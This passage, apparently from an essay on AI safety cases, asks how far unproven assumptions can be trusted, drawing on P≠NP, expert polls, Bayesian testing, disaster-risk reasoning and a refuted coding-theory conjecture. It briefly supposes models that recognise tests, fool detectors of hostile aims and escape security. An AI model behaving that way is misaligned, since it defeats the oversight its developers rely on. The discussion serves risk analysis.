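Gowers trusts the random model of the primes on the principle that apparent miracles in mathematics happen for a reason, which is a slightly broader version of the idea behind the no-coincidence conjecture. He admits that he can't justify this principle. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, some enormous even number could not be written as a sum of two primes, even though the expected number of ways to do so is at least 10¹⁵, and nobody can imagine a reason for that. He suggests that "the conjecture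 is almost certainly true" means that such reasons very rarely turn up.

He applies the principle only to natural statements, meaning ones that don't depend on arbitrary constants. The claim that Goldbach's conjecture fails only for powers of 2^1,000,000,000 is consistent with every case computers have checked, but nobody believes it, because nothing about primes makes that number special. This is a problem for alignment researchers, who often make a premise precise by choosing a figure. "At most one task in 100,000" is exact, but there is no theoretical reason to choose that number, so general experience of how mathematics behaves gives the claim little support.

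### The case for P≠NP

Most researchers are more confident that P≠NP than that factoring is hard, although nobody has proved either. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson argues that the probability of P≠NP is nearer 99% than 50%, because the hypothesis has passed severe tests that there would be no good reason to expect it to pass if it were false.

Researchers have shown that tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete and have found efficient algorithms for tens of thousands of others. A single problem on both lists would prove that P = NP, but none has appeared, although the lists often come very close to overlapping. In 3-SAT, for example, each condition mentions three variables and fails for only one of their eight combinations of values, so random values meet about 7/8 of the conditions. An efficient algorithm can achieve this fraction. Johan Håstad proved that P would equal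 NP if an efficient algorithm could always do better by any fixed amount, even if it only had to succeed when all the conditions can be met together. The algorithm and the proof are unrelated, but they arrive at exactly the same fraction. Aaronson gives further examples and compares the boundary between the two lists to an invisible electric fence.

Aaronson also thought that coincidences of this kind supported a stronger claim, that 3-SAT takes about cⁿ steps for some constant c above one. He and two colleagues had found an algorithm that takes roughly N^(log N) steps on a certain kind of game of size N, and a way to turn a 3-SAT problem with n variables into such a game of size roughly 2^√n. Together, these results solve 3-SAT in roughly (2^√n)^√n = 2ⁿ steps, which is no better than trying every combination. If either result had been somewhat stronger, the two would have given a much faster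 algorithm for 3-SAT. Aaronson asked why unrelated results would keep stopping just short of such an algorithm if one existed.

The stronger claim is essentially the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to be false in October 2026. The near misses were still good evidence, but only about large errors. The new algorithms shrink the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than log n, and the sizes in Aaronson's example are too approximate for a coincidence between them to have revealed so small a reduction. Such a coincidence might well have revealed an algorithm that took only n¹⁰ steps. P = NP would require a polynomial-time algorithm like that, so most of Aaronson's argument for P ≠ NP still holds.

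A new conjecture hasn't been tested against thousands of results that could have contradicted it. Researchers can start testing it by working out what else would have to be true if it were, and then checking those consequences. Gowers, following the mathematician George Pólya, argues that a confirmed consequence makes the conjecture much more credible if it would otherwise have been very unlikely, but adds almost nothing if it was likely anyway.

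### What the polls measure

Someone who can't follow these arguments might ask the experts. William Gasarch has polled his fellow computer scientists three times, most recently in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019). The share who said P≠NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. In *Guess Which Way?* (2024), Richard Lipton, a complexity theorist who has publicly defended agnosticism on the question, describes this as growing confidence.

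Most of the rise probably comes from how Gasarch asked the question. In 2002 people could answer however they liked, and 22% said they didn't know. The 2019 form offered only yes and no. Among people who chose a side, the share for P≠NP was 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019.

Of the respondents Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem, 99% said that P≠NP. These experts were much less united about factoring: 62% thought that it has no polynomial-time algorithm, 31% thought that it has one, and 7% didn't know. None of them was confident, but nearly a third guessed that the assumption behind Rabin's scheme is false. They may still have been willing to bank online, since a polynomial-time algorithm could exist without anyone finding it, or could be too slow to matter at today's key sizes.

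Gowers has a similar view of factoring, partly because of what happened to the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Like factoring, that problem seemed to lie between the easy ones and the NP-complete ones. In 2017 László Babai showed how to solve it in quasipolynomial time, by an argument that Gowers calls remarkable and unexpected. Something similar could happen to factoring.

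A poll measures how many experts hold a view, not how confident they are. If every expert were 70% sure that P≠NP, 100% of them would answer that P≠NP. A poll's reliability also depends on how much the respondents know. When Gasarch asked whether every problem that can be solved efficiently with random choices can also be solved efficiently without them, 98% of the experts said yes, compared with 60% of everyone else. A conjecture published last year has hardly any experts apart from its authors, who would like it to be true.

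### The effect of testing

These grounds set our initial confidence in a new assumption, called the *prior*. Bayes's formula shows how much that confidence should rise when the assumption survives testing. Let p be the prior, and let d be the chance that the testing so far would have exposed the assumption if it were false.

Imagine 1,000 assumptions that all seem as plausible as the one in question. If p is 0.5, about 500 of them are true. If d is 0.9, the testing exposes 450 of the 500 false ones and leaves 50. Of the 550 survivors, 500 are true, which is 91%. In general, the credence after surviving is

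p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

| Prior p | d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

An assumption keeps its prior probability if nobody has tested it, or if the tests could not have shown it to be false. For example, tests can't support the claim that a model has no deceptive motive if the model recognizes every test. Light testing adds very little confidence. If an assumption starts at a probability of 0.5 and survives testing that had a 20% chance of exposing it if it were false, its probability rises only to about 0.56.

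The schemes submitted to NIST give rough values for these numbers in practice. Bernstein's count of the broken ones suggests a prior of about 0.52 and, for the first round of the competition, a d of about 0.64. Both figures are probably too high, since some schemes he counted as unbroken may have undiscovered flaws.

Estimating d is usually harder than calculating with it. Two tests that would each expose half of all false assumptions have a combined d of 0.75 if they look for unrelated faults, but only 0.5 if they look for the same ones. The formula also holds only if a true assumption always survives testing. If reviewers had accepted Simon's claim about lattice problems in August 2026, they would have rejected an assumption that nobody had validly refuted.

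### What precision adds

Joining points on a circle with straight lines cuts the circle into pieces. One point gives one piece, and two, three, four and five points give at most 2, 4, 8 and 16. Six points give at most 31, which disproves the claim that each new point doubles the number, but the claim that the number "grows quickly" is too vague for this result to test.

The exact claim was easier to expose, so its d was much higher, but its exactness did not make it more likely to be true. An exact claim can't be more probable than a vaguer claim it implies, because the vaguer one is true whenever the exact one is. Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.6 that her training method rarely produces hidden hostile aims, and 0.4 that it does so at most one time in a thousand. If she uses the second claim in her safety argument because it looks more scientific, and then doesn't test it, she has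 chosen a premise she thinks is probably false.

Testing can reverse this. Suppose the developer finds a test that would expose the sharp claim 95% of the time if it were false. If the claim passes, the developer's credence in it rises from 0.4 to 0.93, and the vague claim must be at least as credible because the sharp one implies it. A test of the vague claim alone might expose it only 20% of the time if it were false (d = 0.2), so passing would raise credence in it only from 0.6 to 0.65. Gowers's example of the primes works the same way. The random model is much more specific than Goldbach's conjecture, and each time it correctly predicts the number of ways to split an even number into two primes, confidence in both rises.

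Making a premise precise is worthwhile because people can then test it. The no-coincidence conjecture and the stability condition for debate are stated much more precisely than "this model has no deceptive motive". Until people have seriously tried to refute them, their precision is more a reason to work on them than to believe them.

### A proof that depends on the assumption

Developers would normally use an assumption as part of a larger argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how doubt about an argument affects its conclusion. They were writing about risks such as asteroid impacts and accidents in particle physics, for which experts often calculate very low probabilities. Such a calculation gives the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The total probability is

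P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound).

In one of their examples, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

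Suppose a developer has proved that her AI system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously if a certain assumption is true. She is 90% confident in the assumption and thinks the chance of disaster is 30% if it is false. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%. If she improved the proven bound to one in a trillion, the total would still be about 3%, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false.

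To reduce the total risk to one in 10,000, she would need a credence of about 0.9997. Starting from 0.9, the assumption would have to survive testing that exposes 997 of every 1,000 false assumptions. She could also reduce the chance that a false assumption leads to disaster, for instance by limiting what the system can do. If that chance fell from 0.3 to 0.003, the total risk would fall to about 0.03% without further testing.

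Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a moderate estimate of a disaster's probability as raise it, but is more likely to raise an extremely low one. If a report puts the probability at one in a billion, nearly any other answer would be higher.

Flaws in arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with flaws is higher. In 1999 physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven had less than two chances in a billion per year of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance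 of containing one, which is far higher than the risk they calculated.

The safety case for the collider did contain a flaw. The case rested partly on the fact that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. But nobody could make this argument on a destroyed planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark, who later wrote *Provably safe systems* with Omohundro, and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. The formula needs a separate estimate of what happens when an argument is unsound because, as in this case, a flawed argument can have a correct conclusion.

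Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory. Checking a proof in Lean can remove nearly all errors of calculation, but it can't detect an error of model, which is a mistake in how people applied a theory to a particular case. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected it to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million, because they had left out what one kind of lithium would do. They understood nuclear theory well and knew how high the stakes were. An AI developer could similarly have a flawless proof and a true assumption about AI models of a certain kind, but be wrong in thinking that her own model is of that kind.

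### Combining assumptions

Most safety arguments need several premises. If an argument needs two independent premises and a developer has a credence of 0.7 in each, the probability that both are true is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If she instead has two separate arguments for the same conclusion, each needing only one of these premises, the probability that at least one premise is true is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The same two premises can therefore support a conclusion weakly or fairly strongly, depending on whether it needs both of them or only one.

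Ord and colleagues found a good example of the second arrangement in a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The study made three arguments, each covering the case in which the earlier ones failed. The first was that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. The second was that a black hole that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced black holes like it that the Earth would have stopped. The third was that dangerous black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

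Hybrids in cryptography use the same arrangement, and correlation is the weak point in both cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common cause, such as a fault in the data the developer used to train both the model and the program that checks it, makes both of her premises false. Otherwise the premises are independent, and each still has an overall credence of 0.7. The chance that at least one is true then falls from 0.91 to 0.86. Correlation helps when she needs both premises, because the chance that both are true rises from 0.49 to 0.54.

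An AI developer might rely on the claims that her detector would find a hostile aim in a model and that her security would contain the model if it had one. Either claim, if true, would be enough to prevent a disaster. But a model clever enough to fool the detector is more likely than others to be clever enough to escape. If her credence that her security would hold is 0.7 in general but only 0.4 for models that fool the detector, she should use 0.4 when working out how much protection the security adds to the detector.

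### When people disagree about the prior

Someone could object that these calculations all start from a made-up number. A supporter of an alignment premise might start at 0.8 and a critic at 0.2. They may differ partly because the supporter is comparing the premise with conjectures by good mathematicians, and the critic is comparing it with security claims for new designs, about half of which failed in NIST's competition.

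Strong testing would make the disagreement much less important. If the premise survived testing with d = 0.99, the supporter's confidence would rise to 0.998 and the critic's to 0.96. If it survived weaker testing, with d = 0.2, they would reach only 0.83 and 0.24, and would still disagree about almost everything that depended on the premise. A long testing history is valuable partly because it moves people who started far apart closer to agreement.

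Without such testing, the supporter and the critic can still check whether their disagreement affects the decision. If there is a 0.3 chance of disaster when the premise is false, the supporter's 0.8 confidence in the premise implies a risk of about 6%, and the critic's 0.2 implies about 24%. Both risks are far too high for a system that could do irreversible harm, so neither would release it based on this premise.

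Refusing to use numbers until everyone agrees on them would be a mistake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the debate about AI with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The engineers who warned about Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on, and risk managers generally have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. They can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, because doing nothing also carries risks.

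### The proximity-gaps conjecture

In 2025 researchers refuted a precise assumption that designers had built into proof systems that blockchains use to check long computations without repeating them. A prover carries out the computation and encodes it as long strings of numbers, and a verifier reads only a few positions in them.

The encoding is usually a Reed–Solomon code, which treats k numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at n points, using arithmetic modulo a large prime or in another finite field. The ratio k/n is the code's *rate*, R. The verifier wants to know whether each string is close to such a list, meaning it differs from one in only a small fraction of places. To save work, she tests many strings at once. With two strings f and g, she picks a random multiplier z and tests only f + zg.

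This could go wrong if two bad strings combined into a good one. In the simplest code, k is 1 and every valid string repeats a single number. Working modulo 7, the strings (0, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 2) both differ from every valid string in at least two places. But when z is 2, their combination is (0, 3, 0), which differs from (0, 0, 0) in only one. The same happens when z is 5 or 6, but not for the other four values. A cheating prover would therefore have a three in seven chance of getting a combination that is closer to valid than either original string. Real systems choose z from so many possibilities that a few bad ones don't matter, but the verifier needs a guarantee that there are only a few.

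*Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) describes the property that provides this guarantee, called a *proximity gap*. A code has a proximity gap if, in every such family of combinations, either all are close to valid strings or most are far from them. Researchers had proved that Reed–Solomon codes have this property when "close" means differing in at most a fraction 1 − √R of the places, a limit called the Johnson radius. In 2020 Eli Ben-Sasson and four colleagues conjectured that the property holds almost up to 1 − R, the theoretical maximum, called *capacity*.

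The difference affects how many positions the verifier has to check. If R is 1/4, the Johnson radius is 0.5 and capacity is 0.75. When a string is wrong in half of its positions, each random check misses the error half of the time, so it takes 128 checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 2⁻¹²⁸. When the string is wrong in three-quarters of them, 64 checks are enough. A designer who believed the conjecture could use about half as many checks as one who relied only on proven results.

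*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) proves that the conjecture is false up to capacity and disproves two related ones. It describes these conjectures as underpinning the security and efficiency of many modern proof systems. According to a notice from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (2025), one of the refutations follows from results already in the literature. Anyone could therefore have refuted that conjecture for some time by combining it with published theorems.

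Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, then gave a simple counterexample to the conjecture as Ben-Sasson and colleagues had stated it. The counterexample applies at distances that fall short of capacity by an amount proportional to 1/log n, where n is the length of the string. If the constant of proportionality were one and the logarithm base 2, it would apply at a distance of 0.70 for strings of about a million numbers, when capacity is 0.75. Haböck helped refute the conjecture although his employer, StarkWare, where Ben-Sasson also works, had an interest in it because the company's products use these proof systems.

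The conjecture had many of the virtues people look for in an assumption. Mathematicians had stated it exactly, it was about codes rather than any one product, and it belonged to an active field. But it survived its first five years partly because few people had attacked it effectively. *When Lists Go Super Saiyan*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, links the burst of refutations to a prize the Ethereum community had offered. If someone had started at 0.7 in 2020 and thought ordinary research had a 20% chance of exposing a false conjecture by 2025, the formula would have put her at only 0.74 just before it failed. People who designed systems as though the figure were 0.99 were relying on evidence they didn't have.

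The harm was limited because the conjecture failed gradually. Even if there are more bad multipliers than people thought, a cheating prover still has to draw one to forge a proof. Designers can also fall back on the Johnson radius and make more checks, though this makes proofs longer. Designers could reasonably accept a moderate credence in the conjecture because, in the formula of Ord and colleagues, the chance of a disaster if it was false was small. A developer who assumes that her model has no deceptive motive may have no similar fallback if she is wrong.

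Weaker claims than the conjecture may still be true. Crites and Stewart proposed replacements that change it as little as possible, and Kambiré (2026), in *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*, notes that much of the range above the Johnson radius is still unresolved. Goyal and Guruswami proved that some related codes, including Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen points, do have proximity gaps almost up to capacity. According to *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation was offering $1 million in July 2026 for proving or disproving the remaining conjectures. The prize should raise d for any that survive.

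### What a given credence permits

How much credence an assumption needs depends on what people use it for. A low credence is enough to guide research, since a researcher who turns out to be wrong mostly loses time. Gowers spent a long time early in his career trying to prove a statement that turned out to be false, and some of his ideas from that work helped him solve other problems. András Salamon, who answered Gasarch's poll, believes that P ≠ NP but tries to spend one working day in ten exploring what would follow if P = NP. An alignment researcher could sensibly spend years on the no-coincidence conjecture with a credence of 0.3 in it, especially if she would learn something important by refuting it.

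A somewhat higher credence can justify using an assumption in one layer of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose that the other layers leave a 1% chance of disaster, and a developer adds one that works only if a certain assumption is true. If her credence in the assumption is 0.7, whether or not the other layers fail, the new layer cuts the risk to 0.3%. If her credence is only 0.4 in the cases where the other layers fail, the risk falls to 0.6%. Either reduction is worth having. But a layer can reduce the risk only in proportion to her credence that it will work when the others fail, and she loses the benefit if she uses it as an excuse to weaken them.

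Relying on a single assumption is reasonable when a failure would do little damage. If a company has 0.9 credence in the assumption behind a program that sorts invoices, and the program has a 0.3 chance of failing if the assumption is false, the chance of failure is about 3%. If a failure would cost $10,000 to fix, the expected loss is $300, which many companies would accept.

The standard is much stricter for a system that could kill everyone. Ord and colleagues worked through an example for the Large Hadron Collider, using a world population of about 6.5 billion. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, a figure they chose only for illustration, then the chance that the safety argument was unsound, multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case, would have to be below 1.5 in ten million. With the developer's 0.3 chance of disaster if her assumption is false, her credence in it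 would have to be at least 0.9999995. If she started at 0.5, the assumption would have to survive testing that misses only about one false assumption in two million. The testing of factoring still left nearly a third of Gasarch's experts guessing that an efficient algorithm exists, so it falls far short of that standard.
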